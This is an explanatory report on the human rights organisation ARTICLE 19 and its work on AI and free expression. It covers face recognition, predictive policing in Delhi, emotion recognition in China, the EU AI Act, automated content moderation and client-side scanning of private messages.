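# ARTICLE 19's work on AI, free expression and human rights

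## What is ARTICLE 19, and how does it apply free-expression law to AI?

ARTICLE 19 is a London-based human rights organisation that works on freedom of expression and access to information. It was founded in 1987 and named after Article 19 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which proclaims everyone's right to hold opinions and to exchange information and ideas. Most of its work is traditional free-speech advocacy, such as training journalists, intervening in court cases and lobbying on draft laws. According to its *Report and Financial Statements For the year ended 31 December 2024* (2024), it had an average of 169 staff that year and regional offices in Bangladesh, Brazil, Canada, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, Senegal, Tunisia and the United States. The offices in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya and the Netherlands have their own boards and make their own management decisions, while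 the rest report to London. ARTICLE 19's *International Impact Report 2025* lists eight "hubs", while European Partnership for Democracy's member profile, *Article 19*, lists nine.

ARTICLE 19's digital programme began long after the organisation was founded, and it dates its work in technical communities to 2014. Engineers in those communities write standards that can make it easier or harder for a government to block a website or trace a user, so ARTICLE 19 wanted them to consider human rights while they were still designing. Its work on AI also came through technical communities. By 2018 ARTICLE 19 was co-chairing working groups in the AI ethics initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), advising the Internet Engineering Task Force on AI in network management, and participating in the Partnership on AI, a forum that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook and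 IBM had set up. It had already stated its basic demand in evidence to a House of Lords committee in September 2017, that respect for international human rights be the minimum requirement for any AI system.

### The three-part test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which made the Declaration's promises binding on the states that ratify it, also protects expression in its Article 19. The right to hold an opinion is absolute, but a state may limit expression if the limit passes the three-part test: it must be set out in law, serve an aim on the treaty's list (the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals), and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The burden of justification is on the state, not the speaker.

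Suppose the police want to put face-recognition cameras along the route of a demonstration and match every passing face against a database. ARTICLE 19 argues that free-expression law applies even if nobody bans the march or censors a placard, because people who expect the police to identify them will stay at home, or will come and say less. *Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which ARTICLE 19 wrote with Privacy International, a London group that investigates surveillance, treats this chilling effect as the main link between AI and speech.

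The police would first need a law that authorises this use of the cameras and is precise enough for a marcher to foresee what may happen to her image. A general power to keep order would not be enough, because it leaves officers free to scan whom they like. The cameras must also serve an aim the treaty permits. Preventing violence qualifies as protecting public order, but if the real purpose is to list who attends opposition rallies, the cameras fail the test at this stage. Most disputes, though, are about necessity and proportionality. The questions include whether officers on the street looking for a few known suspects could deal with the same threat, how many innocent people the cameras scan for each suspect they find, and how long the police keep the images.

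ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International hold that mass surveillance is inherently disproportionate, while targeted surveillance can be lawful if it passes all three parts of the test. On that view, scanning a whole crowd fails the test even if the law is well drafted and the threat is real. A government could accept the test but argue that cameras are targeted if they look only for listed suspects and immediately delete every other face. The treaty's wording does not settle the point. The two organisations gave no figure for how many people such cameras keep away. They reported that machine learning had identified around 69% of protesters who hid their faces with caps and scarves, but their source is a 2016 newspaper story about a Russian face-matching app, which is weak support for such an exact number.

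The treaty binds states. For businesses, including the company that sells the cameras, the main text is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, a state must protect people from abuses by companies, a company must respect human rights wherever it operates, and both must provide for remedy. The company's responsibilities include human rights due diligence. Before the sale, the vendor would have to find out whom the police intend to scan and what has happened to protesters in that country, then restrict the product or refuse the contract if necessary. It would also have to check afterwards how the police use the product, report publicly on these steps, and help to remedy any harm it has contributed to. These responsibilities apply whether or not the state meets its own obligations, so the vendor cannot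 excuse itself by saying that its customer was a lawful police force. In most countries, however, companies can ignore the Principles without breaking the law, a weakness that matters for ARTICLE 19's later arguments.

### From privacy to "governance with teeth"

Jackson (2018), in *Civil Society Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Free Expression*, identifies Vidushi Marda of ARTICLE 19 as the primary author of the 2018 report. The report's premise is that privacy and free expression depend on each other, because people need some room to think and talk unobserved before they have anything to say in public. Machine learning reduces that privacy mainly through inference. In one experiment that ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International cite, French researchers could pick out 75% of mobile phone users in a dataset from two of the apps they used, and 95% from four. Data protection law mostly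 covers information about identifiable people, and it is less effective when software can turn anonymous records back into personal ones. The report also repeats, with little skepticism, a 2011 finding that typing patterns reveal whether someone is nervous or sad. ARTICLE 19 was far more critical of such claims in its later study of emotion recognition in China.

The two organisations consider uses of AI one at a time and ask what data protection, consumer, competition and free-expression law already cover. They reject both the idea that AI is too new for any existing rule to apply and the demand to regulate the technology itself, whatever people use it for. They repeatedly find a gap in enforcement, since most of the rules written specifically for AI in those years were voluntary industry codes and ethical frameworks. They ask states to review their laws and amend them where necessary, and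 propose that policymakers identify "human rights critical" uses of AI, by analogy with the safety-critical systems that run power grids and water supplies.

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International argue in the report that the threat from AI lies in its everyday use and "does not take the form of a super-intelligent machine dominating humanity." They thought artificial general intelligence was decades away, if it was plausible at all, and complained that press coverage of it drew attention and money from present harms. Their only source for that forecast was a magazine essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and they wrote the report years before chatbots came into general use.

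A year later, ARTICLE 19 focused on the enforcement gap in *Governance with teeth* (2019), which criticised voluntary AI ethics at a time when companies and at least 25 governments were publishing principles or strategies. ARTICLE 19 objected that "ethics" has no shared definition, so companies supply their own case by case, and that there is no rule for choosing between conflicting principles. Its main objection was that companies face no consequences for breaking their commitments. Google published AI principles after its staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, but did not disclose how far the principles governed its work. It later appointed an ethics board, some of whose members had views at odds with those principles, and dissolved it within days. Microsoft announced that its internal committee had stopped some sales, but not which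 ones or why. Facebook funded an ethics institute in Munich while researchers were finding that its system delivered advertisements differently by race and gender. In none of these cases could an affected person complain to anyone with the power to act.

These well-chosen examples show that ethics programmes can coexist with bad conduct, but not that the programmes made no difference elsewhere. The paper's best argument is directed at the technical research field known as fairness, accountability and transparency. Critics had pressed face-recognition vendors to make their products equally accurate for all racial groups. ARTICLE 19 suggests that if they succeed, the system will be fair by a common technical definition, and police will be able to use it to identify everybody at a demonstration equally well. Whether police should have such a system is a question about rights that can't be settled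 by measuring its accuracy.

ARTICLE 19 proposes that every assessment begin by identifying the rights holders (the people a system affects) and the duty bearers (the state or company that deploys it). Courts and UN bodies have balanced competing rights for decades, and the law gives injured people a way to seek a remedy. ARTICLE 19 acknowledges that rights advocates also have things to learn, especially about trade-offs that engineers cannot avoid, such as between fairness and accuracy. It also accepts that human rights are a minimum and that ethics may reasonably go further.

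There are serious objections to this. Human rights law binds mainly states, and only those that have ratified the relevant treaty. For companies, ARTICLE 19 relies on the Guiding Principles, which no court enforces directly, so to some extent it is replacing one voluntary text with another, though a better one, because the Principles have an agreed content and the backing of governments. The law is also slow. ARTICLE 19 intervened in 2020 in a challenge to secret surveillance under Poland's Anti-Terrorism Act, and the European Court of Human Rights gave judgment in May 2024. A software company can release several generations of a product in that time. The law is also vague for engineers. "Proportionate" does not specify an error rate or a retention period, and it is not much help in choosing between two statistical definitions of fairness that one system cannot satisfy together. ARTICLE 19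 expects case law to guide such choices, but in 2019 courts had decided few such cases.

Ethics codes remain inadequate despite these objections. The Polish applicants waited years, but they won, and no company's ethics board offers a comparable result. The objections do suggest that applying rights law to AI effectively requires statutes that translate "necessary and proportionate" into specific duties and name a regulator to enforce them. In 2019 ARTICLE 19 was still mostly asking industry to "affirm" its commitment to the Guiding Principles and states to "reaffirm" theirs, which offered little means of enforcement.

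### Predictive policing in New Delhi

*Governance with teeth* lists questions for anyone who builds a predictive policing system: who can demand an account of it, who must be treated fairly, and which institution is responsible for it? Marda took up such questions in her own country, India, with Shivangi Narayan, then a doctoral student at Jawaharlal Nehru University. Their 2020 paper, *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, combines an ethnographic study of how the Delhi Police collect data with an analysis of the laws and institutions around the system. They studied the data people entered into the software because they could not test the software itself from outside.

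The software is the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS). The Delhi Police began developing it in 2015 with a research institute of India's space agency, to map crime hotspots live and analyse patterns of criminal behaviour and suspects, according to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*. A post on an LSE blog lists three inputs: data the system collects from the space agency's satellites every three minutes, historical crime records, and calls to the Dial 100 police helpline.

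The study found that bias enters through the helpline, where a call-taker decides what sort of incident each call reports and where it happened before the call becomes data. In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan describes police who believe that people in poor areas are always fighting and always calling them out, and who see sexual harassment complaints from those areas as women teaching men a lesson. A call-taker who believes this can put a call in the wrong category. Calls can also be mapped to the wrong place, because the police have a poor address database and residents of temporary settlements and informal colonies often have no standard address. Both errors affect the same neighbourhoods and occur before any algorithm runs, so even a flawless model would produce a distorted map. If the police then send more patrols to the hotspots,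 they are likely to record more crime there, and the next map will seem to confirm the previous one.

This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it shows little about how large the effect is. Nobody outside the police can tell how many calls end up in the wrong category, or how far patrols have shifted as a result. SFLC.in finds almost no public information on how the police clean the data or whether they check for bias and error, which rules out an independent audit. Marda told Analytics India Magazine that, more generally, the promise of efficient and fair policing faces "mounting evidence" that these systems reinforce and hide inequality. Narayan later wrote a full ethnography of the Delhi Police, *Predictive Policing and The Construction of The 'Criminal'*.

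Marda had by then criticised India's AI policy on similar grounds. The government wanted rapid adoption for growth and social good, and in her view it put off dealing with the limits of data-driven decisions until after deployment. She proposed that policymakers examine a system's data, then its model, then its application before committing to it. The order matters in Delhi because the trouble there starts with the data, and officials who ask only whether the model is accurate will miss it. ARTICLE 19 also pointed out that India set up its AI task force without any members from civil society.

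### People and money

Quinn McKew, who joined ARTICLE 19 in 2011 and became executive director in 2020, has left. ARTICLE 19's *Honouring Quinn McKew's service as she steps down* credits her with a vital role in building the programme on digital infrastructure and human rights, and announces a search for her successor. She was still in post when the trustees approved the 2024 accounts in October 2025. The board's chair, the media lawyer Bob Latham, signed the foreword to the impact report for 2025, while McKew had signed the previous year's. Barbora Bukovská directs law and policy, according to the 2024 accounts. The Org's *Thomas Hughes* outlines the career of an earlier executive director, who went on to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts.

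The trustee most relevant to AI is David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine. As UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, he wrote *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2018), which examined AI's implications for expression, privacy and non-discrimination. *Governance with teeth* cites that report to support its approach.

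ARTICLE 19 raised £15.0 million in 2024, down from £17.4 million the year before. The US State Department was the largest donor, with £3.47 million. Sweden's aid agency gave about £1.9 million, the Ford Foundation £1.3 million and the foundation Luminate £1.1 million. The accounts have no separate line for AI, but they show restricted income for "global thematic projects" falling from £4.1 million to £2.6 million in one year.

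The donor tables list no technology company by name, though they include more than £1 million in unitemised "other" income. ARTICLE 19's rules forbid money from corporations whose work directly undermines free expression and require it to disclose every corporate gift, but they do not exclude the technology industry as such. ARTICLE 19 has worked with the Swedish security firm Yubico to give more than 600 login keys to human rights defenders. Its closest financial tie to the industry is probably Luminate, which is funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar rather than by a technology company. One of Luminate's directors, Amira El-Sayed, became a trustee of ARTICLE 19 in January 2025. Nothing suggests that Luminate has softened ARTICLE 19's criticism of platforms.

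Dependence on government funding has visibly harmed ARTICLE 19. The State Department and the US aid agency USAID together supplied about a quarter of its income in 2024, and its trustees had listed political change in donor countries among its most significant risks. Funding was cut in the first quarter of 2025, and the Asia work lost more than half its funding "with little warning", according to ARTICLE 19's *International Impact Report 2024*. The organisation had little to fall back on, with free reserves of £0.8 million at the end of 2024 against a target of £1.8 million.

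## Why does ARTICLE 19 want emotion recognition banned, and what has the law done?

Emotion recognition software claims to infer what people feel from their faces, voices, bodies or physiological signals such as heart rate. ARTICLE 19 wants governments to ban it completely, including its design, sale and export. In 2018 the organisation still preferred to judge each use of AI separately, but it took the stricter position in *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of the Chinese market by Vidushi Marda and Shazeda Ahmed. Campaigns against face recognition had peaked only after the cameras were widespread, and Marda and Ahmed wanted opposition to emotion recognition to start earlier.

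### The Chinese market

The two researchers worked from documents, mostly in Mandarin. They searched two academic databases and a business directory. The directory tagged 19 companies as working on emotion recognition, and the researchers chose eight whose products fitted policing, driving or education. They then found 19 more companies through academic and news articles, for a total of 27.

Police customers also supplied data to the companies selling emotion recognition software. Miaodong, a startup in Guizhou province, sold interrogation software that was reportedly right only 50% of the time. The company said accuracy rose to 80% after police in Liupanshui shared archived interrogation videos with it. Neither figure means much unless we know what counted as a right answer. Another company, Xinktech, worked with police officers to label more than 2,000 hours of video, so its software presumably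 learned to reproduce the officers' judgements of what suspects were feeling. A local news story credited a third company, Alpha Hawkeye, with helping to catch 153 "criminals" at Yiwu railway station in a year, but the offence in the headline was carrying two state identity cards.

The products for drivers were milder. A Great Wall Motors car played livelier music when its system classified a reporter as angry. Ping An, China's biggest insurer, demonstrated a system that uses drivers' expressions to model accident risk.

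In schools, Hanwang's Class Care System photographs the whole class once a second and sorts each pupil's behaviour into five categories, including listening, writing and sleeping. Parents and teachers receive weekly scores through an app. The system marked one boy as focused for 94% of his English lessons but rated his participation low because he had answered only one question in a week. At least seven schools had it by December 2017. Marda and Ahmed include Hanwang's system in their survey of emotion recognition, although it scores behaviour and not emotion. Hikvision's system at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School scanned faces every 30 seconds for seven emotions. Some students found that it recorded them as concentrating if they stared straight ahead. In spring 2019 the school announced that it had stopped analysing expressions, though the cameras would still detect a head resting on a desk.

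This evidence shows what companies promised much better than it shows what their products do. Much of it comes from marketing and press reports, which quote few students. Marda and Ahmed acknowledge that Miaodong may no longer be operating, and that Alpha Hawkeye's trials at several stations may have involved only face recognition. None of the companies appeared to have immediate plans to export, which weakens the case for urgency outside China. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that ARTICLE 19 still worried that surveillance systems around the world would adopt such software. Hikvision and Huawei, which already sold cameras and policing platforms abroad, were developing it. The concern about policing later gained some independent support from a BBC News report that a Chinese company had tried its software on Uyghurs, summarised in the University of Notre Dame's *AI emotion-detection software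 tested on Uyghurs*.

### The argument that it does not work

Most of these products depend on basic emotion theory, the view associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman that a few emotions show on the face in the same way in every culture. If that view is wrong, a product can measure a scowl accurately and still misjudge what the person feels. ARTICLE 19 relies mainly on a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who assessed about 1,000 papers and concluded that attempts to read feelings from facial movements alone, without context, "are at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity". Other researchers pooled studies of six emotions, including anger and fear, and found that each was only weakly linked to its supposed expression. The errors may also differ by race. Lauren Rhue ran photographs of basketball players through Face++, a Chinese product, and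 it rated black faces as twice as angry as white ones.

ARTICLE 19 calls the technology "pseudoscientific", which goes further than the review does. Barrett and colleagues also found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than they would by chance. Faces are therefore weak evidence of feelings, and the practical question is whether that is good enough for a decision about one person.

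Suppose border officers screen 10,000 travellers, of whom 100 are lying, with software that correctly classifies 80% of liars and 80% of honest people. It flags 80 liars and misses 20. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 honest travellers, so only about one in 26 of the 2,060 people officers question has lied. Even at 99% accuracy, the software would flag as many honest travellers as liars, 99 of each. In police interrogations where half the suspects are lying, four out of five people flagged at 80% accuracy would be liars. The fifth would be honest, and the police may press that suspect harder because the software appears to confirm their suspicion.

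Vendors tend to defend the software by saying it could prevent rare disasters. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that a spokesman for Taigusys, which sells to prisons and schools, argued that technology could have prevented a security guard from stabbing 41 people in Guangxi. Such attackers are far rarer than the liars in the example, so almost every alarm would be false.

### The argument that it violates rights even if it works

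ARTICLE 19's second argument would apply even if emotion recognition were perfectly accurate. Freedom of expression includes the freedom not to express oneself, and emotion recognition takes away that choice. It also changes how people behave. Chinese academics worried that pupils would develop "performative personalities", feigning interest because the school was measuring it. The technology also affects privacy because it collects sensitive data from everyone in view, often in places people cannot avoid, such as classrooms and stations. ARTICLE 19 considers this unnecessary for protecting public order, so it would fail the three-part test.

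ARTICLE 19's most distinctive argument concerns interrogation. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees that nobody facing a criminal charge will be "compelled to testify against himself or to confess guilt". A 2014 paper from the People's Public Security University of China complained that suspects were staying silent because of this principle in Chinese law, and proposed analysing their fleeting facial expressions as a solution. The proposal was for human observers to do this, but EmoKit later marketed software to police on similar grounds, saying that stricter rules of evidence meant they "urgently need new technologies". ARTICLE 19 reasonably infers that part of the technology's appeal is that it offers a way round suspects' protections.

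Whether this breaches the right to silence is less certain. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right protects a suspect's will to stay silent and does not cover blood or breath samples, which exist regardless of that will. A court could treat an involuntary twitch as either a statement or a sample. ARTICLE 19's legal case is weakest in China, the country it studied, because China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

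ARTICLE 19 also ties the two arguments together more than it should. It often supports its rights claims by pointing to the bad science, for example when it says that the technology imperils human dignity "particularly given" its discredited foundations. If the software improved, the scientific argument would weaken but the rights argument would grow stronger, because software that really detected guilt would threaten a silent suspect more than software that guessed.

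### Objections to a total ban

Medical and assistive uses are the clearest problem for ARTICLE 19's proposed ban. The American company Affectiva says it began with a device, similar to Google Glass, that helped autistic people read other people's social cues. The wearer chooses to use such a device, no authority receives the results, and a mistake usually causes only an awkward moment. ARTICLE 19 explicitly leaves medical uses out of its detailed analysis, yet asks the international community to ban even the "conception" of emotion recognition. It has better grounds for criticising companies such as Taigusys and EmoKit, which said they could detect autism, schizophrenia and depression. No company explained how a system that scores attention would treat a pupil with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

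Driver monitoring is another awkward case. AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera*, which describes Ahmed's findings, lists analysing a motorist's face for distress among the benign uses. Many of the Chinese products also detect fatigue from yawning and blinking, which requires no theory of emotion. The risk comes from how the data is used afterwards. Four highway researchers in Xi'an, for example, proposed combining drivers' expressions, faces and licence details in a "credit database" shared with the police. A rule that kept the data in the car would remove most of this risk and still allow fatigue alarms.

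Some scholars hold that facial expressions are partly universal, since facial muscles can move in only so many ways, and that each culture gives meaning to this basic set of movements. ARTICLE 19 replies that software would still have to cope with cultural differences and discrimination. This is a good objection to a product promised for the whole world, but a weaker one to a system built for one population and one narrow setting. Some Chinese researchers and companies have proposed training on "Chinese faces", but ARTICLE 19 points out that they do not explain how they would represent the country's 56 officially recognised ethnic groups.

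AI has also improved a lot since January 2021. Current models can process speech, images and text together, which gives them some of the context that Barrett and colleagues said was missing. It is therefore harder to argue that no future system could outperform the ones in the study. However, developers still need correct answers to train and test a model, and nobody can observe a feeling directly. Developers can ask people how they feel, which won't work with a suspect who has reason to lie, or they can ask observers to guess. A model trained on police officers' guesses will get better at predicting what officers would guess, even when they would be wrong.

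These objections undermine the case for banning the design of any emotion recognition system for any purpose. The case for banning use by police, border guards, employers and schools still holds up fairly well, because those institutions hold power over people who cannot easily refuse.

### The campaign in Europe

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after ARTICLE 19 published its study. The proposal did not ban any use of emotion recognition. It required most users only to tell people about it and set stricter rules for police and border uses.

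ARTICLE 19 campaigned partly through Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European civil society groups whose main demand was an end to biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. The coalition's petition, a European Citizens' Initiative, fell far short of the million signatures it needed. Reclaim Your Face focused on the identification of people, and civil society groups made their demands about emotion recognition mainly in other joint texts. In November 2021, more than 100 organisations called for the AI Act to prohibit emotion recognition along with several other uses of AI. In May 2022, ARTICLE 19, Access Now, European Digital Rights and two other groups published a paper devoted to emotion recognition. In July 2023, about 150 organisations urged the negotiators of the Act's final text to strengthen its prohibitions. The coalitions wanted bans in one European law, while ARTICLE 19's own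 demand also covers design and export worldwide.

The European Parliament adopted much of this in June 2023, when its negotiating position included a ban on emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The bans on police and border use were dropped in negotiations with national governments. Article 5 of the final Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids anyone to sell or use AI to infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons.

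Police and border agencies may therefore use emotion recognition if other law allows it. The adopted text, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), classes it as high-risk, so providers must meet requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that organisations using a permitted system must also inform the people subjected to it. But the Act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime from this duty, so suspects may never learn that emotion recognition was used on them.

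The Act's stated reasons fit this outcome badly. Recital 44, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, justifies the ban by citing "the imbalance of power in the context of work or education" and the intrusiveness of the systems. A suspect in an interrogation room or an asylum seeker at a border has less power than an employee, and the systems are no less intrusive there. Governments could reply that public security is more important than productivity or classroom attention, but that argument holds only if the software contributes to security.

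### ARTICLE 19's verdict on the Act

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. In *EU* (2024), published the same day, ARTICLE 19 welcomed several prohibitions but was disappointed that legislators had not banned emotion recognition completely. It also criticised the Act's heavy reliance on technical standards and the limits of its ban on remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database).

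That ban covers only live identification by police in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing persons, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating people suspected of listed serious crimes. Police generally need prior approval from a court or independent authority, though in an urgent case they can start scanning and apply within 24 hours. At a demonstration, they could not scan the crowd to see who had come, but they could scan everyone who passes to look for one suspect in a listed crime. Article 5 also does not stop them from running face recognition on the recordings afterwards. ARTICLE 19 calls these "dangerous loopholes", which is consistent with its long-held view that scanning a whole crowd is disproportionate.

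ARTICLE 19 also overstated the Act's limits on predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. It said that the Act "explicitly prohibits" the practice, but Article 5 only forbids assessing the risk that a particular person will commit a crime if the assessment is "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Because the ban concerns predictions about individuals, it generally does not cover forecasts about places. Delhi's hotspot maps, which Marda had criticised in 2020, would mostly fall outside it.

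### Guidelines and the Digital Omnibus

The prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the Commission issued guidelines on them two days later. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that, under the guidelines, the emotion ban applies only when four conditions are met: someone markets or uses an AI system, the system infers emotions, this happens at work or in education, and neither exception applies. According to the law firm Freshfields, the emotions include anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count, so an alarm for sleepy lorry drivers remains lawful. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which excludes software that judges a worker's mood from the wording of an email. The ban prevents a call centre from monitoring emotions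 in its employees' voices, but not in its customers'.

Hikvision's original system in Hangzhou would be illegal in a European school. The version that only detected heads on desks might be legal, and the vendor of a product like Hanwang's could argue that recording who is writing or asleep doesn't infer emotion. That argument would be weaker if the vendor advertised the scores as a measure of interest. Schools and employers can therefore keep much of the surveillance if they stop labelling emotions.

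The Commission said it would start enforcing the prohibitions on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duty to inform people about permitted emotion recognition takes effect the same day, and the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists it among the transparency rules unaffected by recent delays. Outside Europe, Santiago (2026) reported in October, in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, on a proposed statewide workplace ban that would also cover the collection of neural data.

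The delays came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the emotion ban in place. A guide to the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists two new prohibited practices, which concern AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

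The Omnibus set back regulation of the uses that Parliament had failed to ban by postponing the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. Legislators blamed late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Until December 2027, police who use emotion recognition in Europe do so without the safeguards that were supposed to make it acceptable. Some products will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. Under the 2024 Act, however, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

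## How does ARTICLE 19 want automated control of online speech restrained?

ARTICLE 19 wants governments to ban emotion recognition, but it accepts that social media companies need automated content moderation, which is software that finds, ranks, restricts or removes what users post. ARTICLE 19's *Content moderation and freedom of expression handbook* (2023) cites a figure of more than 510,000 comments a minute on Facebook alone. That is over 700 million a day, too many for any workforce to read. But if software wrongly removed one comment in a thousand, it would make about 700,000 mistakes a day. ARTICLE 19 therefore wants to limit what the software may decide alone and to give users a way to challenge its decisions.

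### Where the software goes wrong

The software's accuracy depends on the type of content it is used to detect. ARTICLE 19 concedes that it can be effective against child sexual abuse images, because countries agree that these are illegal and developers have plenty of examples to train it on. It is less accurate with "hate speech" and "terrorist content", because neither term has an agreed definition and the same words can be a threat, a joke or a news report. It is also less accurate in languages other than English, because developers have less text to train it on.

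Facebook once blocked a Sarajevo news outlet from posting a report on Ratko Mladić's conviction for war crimes. The company had wrongly labelled the UN tribunal that convicted him a criminal organisation, so its software treated the article as promoting one. YouTube has removed videos of war crimes in Syria that the Syrian Archive, a documentation project, was trying to preserve as evidence. These cases show that serious errors happen, but not how often. The handbook also describes Facebook suspending women of colour in 2017 for posts that white users had made without penalty. It offers this as an example of bias in automated tools, but the news report it links to was about Facebook's human "moderator army".

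The handbook also predates the use of current language models, which follow the context of a post much better than older classifiers did. But ECNL (2025), a European civil society group, found that the limited accuracy of these models can still suppress legitimate organising, especially when people mobilise against oppressive governments in languages with little training data. Even with better models, someone would still have to decide what counts as "supporting" terrorism.

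A recent Kenyan case shows how much of the problem lies in the rules. A Facebook user wrote "tugeges" in a comment about a group of Kenyan voters. Meta's systems automatically removed the comment because they classed the word as a slur, and a human reviewer upheld the removal, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta oversight body considers company's treatment of political expression in Kenya*. In December 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, reversed the decision. Its *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech* explains that the word should not have qualified as a slur at the time. A far more capable model using the same list of slurs might well have removed the comment too.

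Angela Minayo of ARTICLE 19 Eastern Africa discussed the case in the Oversight Board's *The Most Important Thing Was to Show That Systems Within Platforms Actually Work* (2026). She asked platforms not to remove complex political speech as a first step, and suggested that they pause such posts or send them to a person. She also asked for moderators who know the country's politics and languages. This second request is probably more important, because the human reviewer in this case made the same mistake as the software.

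Legal pressure makes the errors worse. A platform that leaves an illegal post up may have to pay a fine, while one that deletes a lawful post usually loses nothing. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content after a complaint, and ARTICLE 19 notes that it inspired stricter laws in Kenya, Malaysia and India. In Thailand, a court sentenced the editor of the news site Prachatai to a year in prison for being too slow to delete a reader's comment about the king, though the sentence was reduced on appeal to eight months, suspended. A company facing such penalties has reason to set its software to remove doubtful posts. ARTICLE 19 therefore favours broad immunity for platforms for what their users post, and wants courts to decide what is illegal.

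### Upload filters and the terrorist-content dispute

An upload filter checks material before publication and can block it. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, classifies such filters as prior restraint, the legal term for stopping speech in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraint only under the most careful scrutiny, partly because news can lose its value within days. ARTICLE 19 also points out that the public never sees the posts a filter blocks, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the filter was wrong.

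A draft of the EU's terrorist-content regulation, leaked in March 2020, would have let authorities order hosting companies to take "proactive measures" to detect terrorist material and stop people from uploading it again. Companies would also have had one hour to obey a removal order, which need not come from a court. ARTICLE 19's *Comments on leaked draft Terrorist Content Regulation* (2020) called for courts or independent bodies to issue the orders and for companies to have a reasonable time to comply, such as seven days. Under its proposal, police could order immediate removal if someone's life was at risk, and a court would review it within, say, 48 hours. ARTICLE 19 also objected to treating live footage of attacks as terrorist content, since bystanders and journalists film them too.

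The EU adopted the regulation in 2021. Authorities can require companies to act against terrorist content but cannot oblige them to use automated tools, and the text protects material published for journalism, education, art or research. The regulation kept the one-hour deadline and still allows authorities to issue orders without a court. ARTICLE 19 and its allies defeated the filter mandate, but companies that must respond within an hour, day or night, still have a strong incentive to automate.

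In November 2023, ARTICLE 19 and five other organisations challenged the French decree that implements the regulation before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They hoped it would refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which could annul the regulation itself. The Conseil d'État refused in June 2025, which ARTICLE 19's *France* calls "extremely disappointing". According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges found the measures precise and proportionate, and saw no general duty to monitor content.

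Opponents of filters had less success on copyright. The EU required large content-sharing platforms to prevent infringing uploads, which in practice means filtering. *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (Quintais, 2022) describes heavy lobbying from all sides during the legislative process. Poland challenged the rule before the EU's Court of Justice, which agreed in April 2022 that filtering limits free expression but upheld the rule on the understanding that filters must be able to tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. That is hard to do for parody and quotation, where legality depends on context.

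### Scanning private messages

Client-side scanning means checking messages on the user's device before they are encrypted and sent. In the simplest form, the phone computes a digital fingerprint of each picture, compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, and reports any match. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that even the company can't read them, and client-side scanning gets around this protection.

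ARTICLE 19's *Watching the watchmen* (2021) argues that governments must not require general monitoring of content and that platform regulation should not cover private messaging. These principles rule out compulsory scanning. The organisation had already criticised the terrorist-content draft for covering private conversations, and it later urged the House of Lords to reject the UK's Online Safety Bill. It argues similarly against face recognition at demonstrations, where police scan everybody to find a few suspects.

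The child-protection case for scanning is strong. Pictures of abuse can circulate for years, each new copy harms the victim again, and a company that cannot see messages cannot report the pictures in them. Fingerprint matching does not require anybody to read innocent messages. It also targets the one type of content that ARTICLE 19 accepts automation can detect reliably, so its usual argument about errors is weak here. Errors matter more if the law also covers new images or attempts to groom children, because the software must then estimate whether content is abusive.

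The remaining objections concern privacy and future misuse. Once every phone carries the scanner, a government could add protest images to the list of material it searches for, and users would have no way of knowing. Supporters reply that legislators can restrict the list to abuse material and appoint someone to audit it. Scanning will be much easier to accept for people who trust future governments to keep those limits. Apple announced a photo-scanning system in 2021 and abandoned it the next year after critics warned of this kind of misuse.

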